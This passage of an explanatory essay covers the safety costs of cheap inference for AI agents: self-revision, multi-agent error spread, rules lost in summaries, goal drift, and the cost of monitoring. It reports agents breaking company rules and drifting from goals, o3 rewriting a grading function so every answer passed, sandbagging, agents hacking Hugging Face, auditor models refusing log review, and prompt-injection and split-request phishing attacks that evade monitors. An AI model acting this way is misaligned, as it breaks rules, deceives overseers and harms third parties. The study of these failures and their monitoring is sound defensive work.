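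Revising only some answers can also help, but choosing which ones is hard. Zhang trained a filter to make this choice from the first answer alone. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% without revision, 72% when it revised everything and 86% with the filter. On the questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56% to 84%, but with the filter it stayed at 56%.

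The scaffold should also keep every version, since the last is not always the best. *CyberCorrect* (2026) includes a step that judges whether the answer has settled and can go back to an earlier one. If there are tests, the scaffold can stop at the first version that passes. Without tests, there is little reason to run 65 rounds, since most of the gains in these studies came in the first one to three.

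All these rules give equal weight to repairing an answer and spoiling one. If spoiling an answer does λ times as much harm as repairing one does good, the condition for another round becomes r(1 − a₀) > λ × s × a₀. In Zhang's mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B repaired 130 answers and spoiled 44, so its revisions were worthwhile only if λ was below about 3. A revision that breaks a working payment routine could easily cost the shop more than three times what a successful revision saves.

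## Splitting a task among many agents and calls

Delegation divides a job among several agents, whereas a self-critique loop sends the whole job through the model again. In the shop's 2,000-call repair, an orchestrator and four sub-agents use 150 calls to study logs and past changes. After a 13-fold fall in price, the same money would pay for an orchestrator and 64 sub-agents.

### Four ways to arrange a team

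Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements of agents, which differ in how errors spread. Independent workers never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them, so a worker's mistake goes straight into the result. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the subtasks and reads the workers' outputs, so it can stop a worker's mistake, but a mistake in its own plan reaches every worker.

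In a team of peers, agents read one another's messages and debate until they agree. Several agents then see each error, and they might adopt it just as easily as correct it. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets some workers message each other directly, so errors can spread between those workers without passing through the orchestrator.

Errors in the parts of a divided task add up like errors in the steps of a run. If all n parts have to be right, each worker errs with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody checks, the chance that the result is wrong is

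1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an orchestrator catches and corrects a share d of the errors, p falls to p(1 − d), and the chance becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

The amplification factor is how many times more likely the whole result is to be wrong than a single part. It equals the whole result's probability of error divided by p. For small p, the factor is about n without checking and n(1 − d) with checking. In the table, each worker errs 1% of the time.

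| Sub-agents | Result wrong, nobody checks | Result wrong, orchestrator catches 75% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 64 | 47% | 15% |
| 300 | 95% | 53% |

If an orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, a builder can use four times as many parts at the same risk. If the price falls 13-fold and the builder uses 13 times as many parts, the orchestrator has to catch 92% of the errors to keep the risk the same.

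The orchestrator can also make mistakes. If it spoils the plan or the final summary with probability q, the chance of a wrong result is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p(1 − d))^n. With q at 2%, a team of four fails 3.0% of the time, mostly because of the orchestrator, and a team of two would do better without an orchestrator. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as its workers will also tend to miss the errors that calls to that model have in common.

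These formulas apply only if the task needs every part, not if the workers all attempt the same job and a verifier picks one result.

### What 260 configurations showed

Kim and colleagues compared the four arrangements with a single agent, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They tested 260 configurations with the same prompts and tools and matched computing budgets. Relative to a single agent, teams did best on financial analysis, where central coordination raised the share of tasks completed from 34.9% to 63.1%. They did worst on planning in Minecraft, where using independent workers lowered the share from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average, teams and single agents did about equally well.

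A financial question splits easily because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to split because it can take three moves in a fixed order. The centralised teams still divided that work among three agents, and only the third did something necessary. The first looked up the recipe, and the second checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

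Because the budget was fixed, each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. Cheap calls would remove that handicap, so a builder who can afford more of them may see smaller losses. But a larger budget would not make a fixed sequence of moves easier to divide.

In the study, error amplification was 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold under central coordination. The table lists these figures beside the average success rates and the ratio of failures calculated from those rates.

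| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures, relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as the extra work caused by coordination failures, and they estimate it from the text in the records of runs. It cannot be a ratio of failed tasks, because the single agents already failed 53% of theirs. The measure is awkward because it is highest for independent workers, which did not coordinate and had no coordination failures in the study's own count of error types.

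Teams compare much better with a single agent on other measures in the study. Independent teams made only 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, and teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks between about 1.1 and 1.3, slightly higher than the ratio calculated from the averages in the table.

They also fitted a regression to predict success from the model, the task and the coordination measures. It explained 37% of the variation in success across configurations held out from the fit (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, with little more than the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added almost no predictive power. Amplification had no detectable effect of its own. The regression was better at ranking the five arrangements, picking the best one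 for 87% of held-out configurations.

Teams of agents help less once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks, and this is the result that held up best under statistical checks. As models improve, more tasks pass that threshold, so the case for splitting ordinary work weakens while splitting it becomes affordable.

### Rules that disappear between calls

An orchestrator's brief to a sub-agent and the sub-agent's report are both summaries. Either can leave out information that later calls need, as can the condensed history of a long conversation.

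Sometimes the task gets lost when one agent passes it to others. Wang and colleagues examined 59 failed runs by teams in which a manager agent assembles a group of expert agents. In a fifth of these runs, the manager garbled the task or replaced it with another, so the experts never received the real question. Map-reduce scaffolds, which split a request into pieces for separate calls and merge the answers, have also scored worse on safety tests.

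An agent can lose a safety rule more easily than its task, because most steps don't need the rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents lose rules when a scaffold condenses their history. Each episode began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. The main experiment covered seven models and nine rules in 1,323 episodes.

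No model broke a rule when it could see the full history, but after a single summary, models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. Models that had never received the rule did what it forbade in 47% of episodes. The rate after a summary ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5.

Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models have already been trained to refuse many requests that violate such norms, but a company's own rules exist only in the text that the scaffold supplies.

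Several checks suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't, though these figures include some episodes with hostile text meant to get the rule removed. GLM-5.1 always obeyed the rule when given a long, uncondensed history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary.

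Chen also had models act on summaries written by other models. On the company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used one written by DeepSeek-V4. Switching to a cheaper summarising model after testing can therefore change the system's safety, even if the agent stays the same.

The more calls an agent makes, the more often its history is summarized, and each summary can drop a rule. In one of Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of condensing. Suppose a scaffold condenses the history every 50 steps, and a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each time. A 20-step run ends before the first summary, so it can't lose the rule this way. A 75-step run is summarized once and keeps the rule 95% of the time, while a 2,000-step run is summarized about 40 times and keeps it 13% of the time.

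Ordinary work would produce fewer violations than these experiments, because every episode ended with a forbidden request and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Violations fell to 7% when summaries could be up to 300 words long. The problem also occurred outside the experiment's own software. In small tests with DeepSeek-V4, the memory components of three widely used agent frameworks had violation rates of 65%, 95% and 100%.

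Chen's scaffold kept the rules in a separate store and copied them back word for word after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Putting the rules in the system prompt worked equally well in scaffolds that leave that prompt unchanged.

Copying can protect a rule only if somebody has written it down. A rule that a program can check, such as a ban on outside email addresses, is safer in the scaffold itself, where summarizing can't remove it.

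Chen tested summaries of one agent's history, not briefs to sub-agents, but the same loss seems likely in a brief because a new sub-agent starts with only the information in its brief. A builder can guard against this by attaching the rules to every brief automatically instead of relying on the orchestrator to repeat them.

### Drifting away from the goal

An agent may also gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given (goal drift). Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this over more than 100,000 tokens. All the models they tested drifted to some degree when the task was long and other messages pushed against the goal. They found evidence that models become more inclined to continue the patterns in their context as it grows longer.

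*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, but faced pressure from news and stakeholder messages to cut emissions instead. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. When the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share of that money in the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps, the newer models hardly drifted, but the older GPT-4o-mini did. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the full history of one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

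When the goal changed partway through a related test, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. A repair agent could similarly follow the correct policy on new refunds but leave earlier incorrect refunds in place.

The evidence is narrow. The takeover test used a single history from one weak model, with ten repeats. In a simulated emergency room, the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. Thirty steps is also short compared with the runs that cheap calls allow. Still, a common way to save money is to let a cheap model do the routine work and call in a better one when the cheap one gets stuck. The better model may continue the cheap model's mistakes if it receives the whole history, while a summary may leave out the rules.

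### Failures that need more than one agent

Some failures appear only when agents interact. The best-known catalogue is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on records from seven popular systems, studied with the help of six expert annotators. It sorts the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification.

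Misalignment between agents made up 32% of the failures. This category includes drifting off the task (7.4%) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%). Agents rarely ignored what another agent had said (1.9%) or withheld information (0.8%). Many team failures are therefore mistakes that a single agent could also make.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old. Clearer roles and better verification improved the systems' results. Cemri and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that stronger models alone will not remove the failures.

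Later work with newer models supports the emphasis on verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue to agents carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent approved an erroneous result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for gpt-oss-120b. These are correlations, and a verifier has more chances to approve an error in a run that contains more of them.

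**Accepting false claims.** Agents often adopt what other agents tell them. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent held part of the evidence and the group had to work out the facts together. Honest groups could do this, but groups did much worse when an agent with a key piece of evidence lied, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false claim after the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but left it uncertain instead of helping it find the right one.

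The agent in that experiment lied deliberately, but a sub-agent can also introduce a false claim by misreading a log. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a single false statement spreads as agents reuse one another's text. In that model, a group has reached false consensus when adoption of the statement stays above a set level for several rounds.

Pressure to agree can also lead a team of agents to discard a correct view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents estimating probabilities. In one case, criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

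*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework rather than an experiment, separates two causes of false consensus. Agents built on the same model may independently make the same mistake, or they may start with different answers and conform. These causes need different remedies, because keeping agents apart until each has committed to an answer prevents conformity but not shared mistakes.

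A builder may pay for a planner, a worker and a reviewer and find that all three do the worker's job. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes an attempt to evolve separate instructions for a planner and a critic in a team built on a small model, but neither role developed a distinct function. The team used 1.8 to 2.5 times as many calls per step as a single agent and succeeded no more often. A model that small may be unable to play several roles.

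Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested larger models on competition mathematics and science problems. They compared a team of three agents acting as planner, executor and reviewer with a team whose three agents all received the same general instruction to continue the work. Without roles, the agents largely stopped dividing the labour and tended to solve the whole problem one after another. Removing the roles did not lower the accuracy of the team's first submitted answer.

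The roles did affect which agent made which decisions. An answer went to the evaluator only if the third agent, the reviewer, approved it. The evaluator had the solution and returned a hint when an answer failed. Reviewers often withheld approval, so their teams got less feedback and recovered from wrong answers less often. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles for one model, gemma-4, but submitted an answer in every round whether or not the reviewer approved it, the recovery rate rose from 20% to 61%.

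A wrong submission on a mathematics problem carries no penalty and returns a hint. The same cautious reviewer might be worth having if approval would issue a refund. The experiment shows that the power to approve matters a great deal, yet a builder may grant it without much thought when writing a role description.

**Unclaimed work.** When several agents share a job, each may leave a check to the others. This problem is familiar in human organisations, but there is little direct evidence of it in teams of agents. The closest evidence comes from *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), in which agents worked in groups without assigned roles and one member always crashed. In the basic setting, the other agents responded to the crash in 6 of 21 runs. Of their 13 responses, eight only noted the absence, two took over the missing agent's task and three redistributed it.

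Nobody had told those agents to watch for crashes, so the result suggests that builders shouldn't expect agents to fill a gap unprompted, not that these agents neglected a duty. The gap can also be hard to notice from outside. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs by teams of agents often finish without any error signal, and that different models disagree when asked what caused a failure.

At the shop, one sub-agent might list the orders that look like double charges, a second might calculate the refunds, and a third might issue them. If no agent is told to check the list against the payment provider's records, the team can refund customers who paid only once, even though each agent did its part correctly and the record will contain no mistaken step.

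### What splitting can make safer

Delegation also lets a builder limit what each call can do. Suppose the 65 agents in the enlarged team make 30 calls each. If every agent can issue refunds, any of the 1,950 calls could issue a wrong one. Giving only one sub-agent that permission reduces the number of such calls to 30 and, at the same error rate per call, cuts the expected number of wrong refunds 65-fold. That sub-agent can still issue a wrong refund if it acts on a false report from another agent.

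The same separation makes hostile text less dangerous. A sub-agent that reads customers' emails but cannot act can do harm only through its report. If 1% of attacks mislead the sub-agent and 10% of the resulting reports mislead the agent that acts, 0.1% of attacks succeed. The second rate could be much higher in practice because agents readily adopt one another's claims. Limiting the report to an order number, a date and an amount gives an attacker fewer ways to mislead the acting agent.

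Written instructions are a weak way to impose such limits. In one version of Yang and colleagues' experiment, software enforced the roles instead. The planner's message format had no field for a final answer, so the planner could not submit one, whatever the model produced. However, 8% to 17% of runs never finished because the agents used up their allowed attempts at producing a valid message.

Permissions also have to stay narrow while the team of agents works. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes a design that checks an agent's permissions before it can load a new tool, so that the agent cannot gain extra powers by loading one.

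Separate contexts also help because a sub-agent that makes 30 calls on a short brief may finish before the scaffold has to condense its context, and that context doesn't include mistakes other agents made over 2,000 steps. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents working alone left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under central coordination. This advantage depends on the brief, because a sub-agent cannot follow a rule it wasn't given.

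A separate agent can also check the work. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the agents had often failed to use evidence in the record that contradicted the error. They judged that an independent reviewer reading that evidence could have addressed the fault in 74% of runs, and that a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have done so in 67%. They based these judgements on the records and did not rerun the tasks with a reviewer.

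A reviewer that reads only the other agents' reports may repeat their mistake and make it seem better supported. *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition and track where each claim came from. Five reports based on the same misread log would then count as one piece of evidence.

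## The cost of monitoring many more calls

In the shop's 2,000-call repair, a monitor uses half of the calls to check each of the other 1,000. This checking costs money, and it also raises false alarms, each of which a person may have to investigate. The monitor's reading, the false alarms and the human review all grow with the number of calls, but cheap inference directly lowers only the cost of the reading.

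Agents tested before release still need monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused access after finding kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

### How much a monitor has to read

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the cost of monitoring one run as

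cost = κ_in × ΣVₜ + κ_out × m × ΣOₜ,

where the sums cover every point t at which the monitor makes a check. Vₜ is the number of tokens it reads there, Oₜ the number it writes for one verdict, and m the number of verdicts it averages. The prices of reading and writing a token are κ_in and κ_out, and they differ about tenfold between cheap and expensive models. A monitor that reasons step by step before its verdict writes 10 to 100 times as much.

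Suppose a run has 200 steps of 500 tokens each. Reading each step once takes 100,000 tokens. Rereading the whole history at every step takes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million tokens. The table compares four ways of reading that run and one ten times as long. It assumes caching, with the provider charging a tenth of the normal price for text it has stored from an earlier check.

| What the monitor reads | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
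|---|---|---|
| Each step once | 0.1 million tokens | 1 million |
| Whole history at every step | 10 million | 1,000 million |
| The same, with caching | Price of 1.1 million | Price of 101 million |
| Whole history at every tenth step | 1.05 million | 100 million |

If the price falls 13-fold and runs become ten times as long, a monitor that reads each step once costs less than before. A monitor that rereads the whole run so far at every step costs between seven and eight times as much, with or without caching.

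A monitor that uses caching still makes every check, so caching doesn't cause it to miss anything. But caching works only on text that hasn't changed since the last check, so monitoring costs full price again whenever the scaffold condenses the history. Caching also doesn't reduce false alarms, because the number of verdicts stays the same.

Sampling reduces how much a monitor reads and how many verdicts it gives, but it can miss harmful calls. A monitor that reads a random tenth of the steps has a 90% chance of missing a single call that deletes a database. A monitor that reads the whole history at every tenth step eventually covers every call, but possibly too late. Pramod and colleagues measured how long a monitor has between an agent's first harmful commitment and the call that completes the harm. The median was ten messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking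 parts, but only two when hostile text in a tool's output had misled the agent. A check every ten messages would fall within a two-message window only 20% of the time.

A builder can check every action that would be hard to undo and sample the rest. The sample doesn't have to be random. For example, OpenAI's LASER method uses simple classifiers together with reasoning models to find the data most worth examining.

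### What the extra reading buys

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 simulated transcripts. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless runs. A monitor that received the whole history and judged the agent's current action caught many more attacks than one that received only the agent's current message, as the table below shows.

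A monitor's instructions mattered as much as how much it read. A third monitor read the same history but was told to judge the messages' overall purpose. It caught 96% of the split requests, but on prompt injections it was hardly better than chance, and no threshold brought its false alarm rate below 63%.

Other studies also found that single steps show little. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, examined runs in which every step used legitimate tools but the work drifted from the authorised task. They report AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad example as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. The best of nine measures applied to single steps reached 73%. Scoring whole runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, goal and evidence reached 97% to 99%. Those scores came from finished runs. Their online monitor, RGE, judges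 a run while it is under way and needs about one model call per step, so it roughly doubles the number of calls.

A monitor can avoid extra model calls by reading the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, called DART. It adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, compared with 6.7 seconds for a method that simulates the agent's possible next moves. Over 2,000 steps, DART would add 5 to 19 minutes and the simulation nearly four hours. DART needs access to the activations, so a builder who rents a model through a provider can't use it.

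DART adds up small shifts towards unsafe behaviour over the whole run. Ordinary steps also produce small shifts, and over a long run their total can hide an attack. On the benchmark ASEval, where most of each run is harmless, correcting for these ordinary shifts raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had leading models review logs of AI agents' work, which people had already labelled for misconduct. The misconduct included reward hacking (cheating to get a better score on a task) and sandbagging (hiding ability). In one log, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the grading function so that every answer passed, and every auditor noticed. Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review any of the logs.

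| Monitor | What it reads | Share caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, simplest monitor | Current message | 78% of split requests, 82% of injections | Up to 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues, action monitor | Whole history so far | 94% of split requests, 99.7% of injections | Up to 10% |
| DART on MT-AgentRisk | Activations | All attacks | 12% on average |
| DART on ASEval | Activations | 60% to 85% of attacks | None |
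| Hall and Thompson, best auditors | Agents' logs | Nearly all reward hacking, about 80% of sandbagging | 5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. Pramod and colleagues used synthetic transcripts, and they warn that good results on these don't show that a monitor would withstand a determined attacker.

Detecting an attack doesn't always stop it. DART flagged every attack in MT-AgentRisk, but 25% still succeeded because DART only adds a warning to the conversation and lets the agent continue. Flags can also come at the wrong time. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, even the best design raised its first flag during the harmful stretch in only half of the split-request attacks. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

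### How false alarms multiply

The false positive rate is the share of harmless calls that a monitor wrongly flags. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a day, one of which is harmful, and the monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor would raise about 1,000 false flags a day. Even if it always catches the harmful call, only about one flag in 1,000 is real.

With ten times as many calls, there are 10,000 false flags a day. If the extra calls are as risky as the old ones, ten calls are harmful and about one flag in 1,000 still catches a harmful call. If the extra calls are harmless votes and critiques, only about one flag in 10,000 does. To keep the queue at 1,000 flags a day, the company has to cut the false positive rate to 0.01% or exempt calls that can't do damage from monitoring.

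Benchmarks make this problem look smaller than it is, because they contain far more misconduct than ordinary work does. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of harmful runs and flag 10% of harmless ones. On a benchmark where half the runs are harmful, 90% of its flags would be correct, but if one run in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 0.1% would be. Pramod and colleagues therefore compare monitors by the share of harmful runs they catch at a fixed false positive rate.

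Raising the threshold does not always help. Many monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives the top score to 5% of harmless runs, its false positive rate will be at least 5% at any threshold that still lets it flag runs.

False alarms also interrupt long runs more often than short ones. If the scaffold stops a run at the first flag, and each harmless call has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, false alarms stop 2% of 20-call runs, 18% of 200-call runs and 86% of 2,000-call runs. A builder whose monitor worked well on short runs may then be tempted to let the agent continue after a flag.

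Monitors sometimes raise false alarms when an agent refuses a harmful request. Pramod and colleagues included runs in which the agent refused at the point where it would have had to act, and most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them. If a company's agents refuse many harmful requests, its reviewers could spend much of their time checking these refusals.

### Why people become the bottleneck

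Suppose a monitor call costs one cent and a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends five minutes on each flag. The table shows what happens if the price of a call falls 13-fold and the company spends the savings on more calls.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' calls | 1 million | 13 million |
| Cost of machine monitoring | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Reviewers' time | 83 hours | 1,083 hours |
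| Cost of human review | $5,000 | $65,000 |

The company needs about ten full-time reviewers before the price cut and about 135 after it. If it doesn't hire them, most flags will go unread, or reviewers will spend less than half a minute on each. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for every real one may also become less careful.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, according to Hall and Thompson. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 33 years to read them all.

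METR had models read the transcripts instead, which cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. By the end, its rate limit was 400 million tokens a minute, about as much text as a million people could read in that time. A 13-fold fall in price would have cut the bill to about $31,000, but METR's staff would still have had to decide which of the models' findings to believe. They warned that the models were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

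Cheap inference can indirectly reduce the work of human reviewers, because the company can afford a stronger monitor or several verdicts on each call. This helps only if the false positive rate falls as fast as the number of calls rises. Averaging or voting across several verdicts from one model won't clear a harmless action that the model always flags as suspicious.

### Review in tiers

In tiered review, a cheap monitor checks every call and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. Suppose the first monitor costs a tenth of a cent per call, catches 95% of harmful calls and flags 1% of harmless ones. It passes on about 10,000 of every million calls. The second monitor costs 50 cents per call because it reads the surrounding run. It confirms 90% of the harmful calls it receives and dismisses 99% of the harmless ones.

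About 100 false flags then reach people each day, which one reviewer can handle. Machine monitoring costs $6,000 a day, compared with $500,000 if the second monitor checked every call. But the two monitors together catch only 85.5% of harmful calls, because both must flag a call before it reaches a person. Each added tier reduces false alarms but also misses some harmful calls.

The example assumes that the second monitor can easily dismiss the first one's false alarms, but two models will often flag the same harmless calls. If the second monitor dismisses only 90% of the false alarms, 1,000 still reach people each day, as many as with the single monitor.

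*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) tested tiers of model instances on medical safety. The design imitates a hospital, where a nurse passes difficult cases to a doctor and then to a specialist. It beat other methods on four of five healthcare benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. Removing the first tier hurt results the most, and using stronger models in the early tiers improved them by over 2%. A builder who puts the weakest model first to save money may therefore lose more performance than expected. In a separate trial, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy in sorting patients by urgency from 40% to 60%. These tests didn't measure false alarms over millions of calls, so they are better evidence for using tiers than for any estimate of the savings.

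The first tier doesn't have to be a language model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detecting cheating in real time with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Small language models can also be adequate for some threats. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on split requests, monitors that read the whole history kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On prompt injections, however, the action monitor's AUC fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the small one.

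### Judging whole runs

A company can also reduce false alarms by having the monitor give one verdict per run. If a million calls a day make up 5,000 runs of 200 steps, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of runs raises 250 false alarms a day, a quarter as many as the monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of calls. If the runs become ten times as long but their number doesn't change, there are still 250 false alarms a day, unless longer runs look more suspicious. The drift that DART had to correct suggests that they might.

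Each alarm takes longer to review, though. A 200-step run contains about 75,000 words, which take a person around five hours to read, so 250 full runs would take about 1,250 hours. Whole-run verdicts save human time only if the monitor also shows the reviewer where to look. DART identifies the piece of text that contributed most to its alarm, and RGE records when the agent departed from its role, goal or evidence.

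*The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, concludes that checking only the final result becomes less informative as runs get longer. Monitors therefore have to judge the whole record of a run. There is also little research on the subject. The paper's first search found 1,419 papers on long tasks, and only ten were mainly about theory, reliability or the oversight of long-running agents.

Whole-run verdicts come too late to stop a refund or a deletion, so the shop would still need to check those few calls beforehand.

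Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. If a monitor flags a share x of runs, catches a share c of bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, then

share of bad runs = (x − f) / (c − f).

If a monitor catches 80% of bad runs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of runs overall, about 4% of the runs are bad. This way of estimating the share of bad runs works only when misconduct is fairly common. With 5,000 runs a day, the number of false flags varies by about 15 from day to day by chance, so a single bad run would not noticeably change the total.

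### What OpenAI does

In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents after they had finished working. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session's tool use and written reasoning. The system looked for behaviour that went against the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

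By October, OpenAI had added more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in this order:

| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Probes that read the model's activations |
| 1 | A model that reviews the agent's behaviour |
| 2 | An agent that investigates |
| 3 | An automated investigation |
| Last | People who respond |

*Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough?* (2026) describes probes that examine a model's activity at every token it produces and pass on worrying signals. The stated aim is to let people intervene before an incident gets worse, since a review after the session often comes too late for that.

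Monitoring on this scale is expensive even for a company that runs its own models. OpenAI describes the computing cost as substantial, according to *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next* (2026).

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. It can use the incidents and simulated attacks to measure how many bad cases the monitors catch, but it needs ordinary traffic to measure how many false alarms they raise. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in the system's coverage as of July. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

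### Are many readable steps easier to oversee?

Systems that make many calls may still be easier to oversee than a single stronger model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that each part of an agent built from language models does a job people can understand, and that the parts communicate in text people can read. A stronger model does more of the same work internally, where nobody can follow it. So if two systems are equally capable, the one that relies more on readable steps and less on a powerful model should be safer.

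Cheaper calls usually come with a stronger model, so a builder may get both more steps to read and more reasoning that nobody can follow. This weakens the argument that cheap calls improve safety by making it affordable to build capable systems from weaker models.

People also can't read all of an agent's output, even when it is readable. A run of 2,000 steps at 500 tokens each produces about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. In practice another model reads the output, and overseers have to trust that model's judgement, as METR did.

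An agent's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, in which case it isn't useful to a monitor. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models were. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), it warned that similar declines in monitorability in future models would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is also studying why Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI treats monitoring of written reasoning as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on the model being well aligned.

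A record of actions is less vulnerable to this problem, because a refund appears in the log whatever the agent wrote about it. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the monitor that evaluated actions did well on both kinds of attack, so part of Christiano's argument can hold even if written reasoning becomes unreliable.

Some harm is visible only across many steps. In one of Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, a user asks an agent to find a company's staff login page, write an email that appears to come from the IT department, create an email account and save the replies. Each request could be innocent on its own, but together they amount to stealing employees' passwords. In this transcript, 42 messages separate the agent's first harmful commitment from its decision to send the stolen data to the attacker.

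If an orchestrator gives each of those requests to a different sub-agent, no sub-agent's record shows the plan. Suppose 65 sub-agents make 30 calls of 500 tokens each. A monitor that rereads each sub-agent's own history after every call reads about 15 million tokens, but it can't connect what different sub-agents do. Rereading the combined history of all the sub-agents after every call takes about 950 million tokens.

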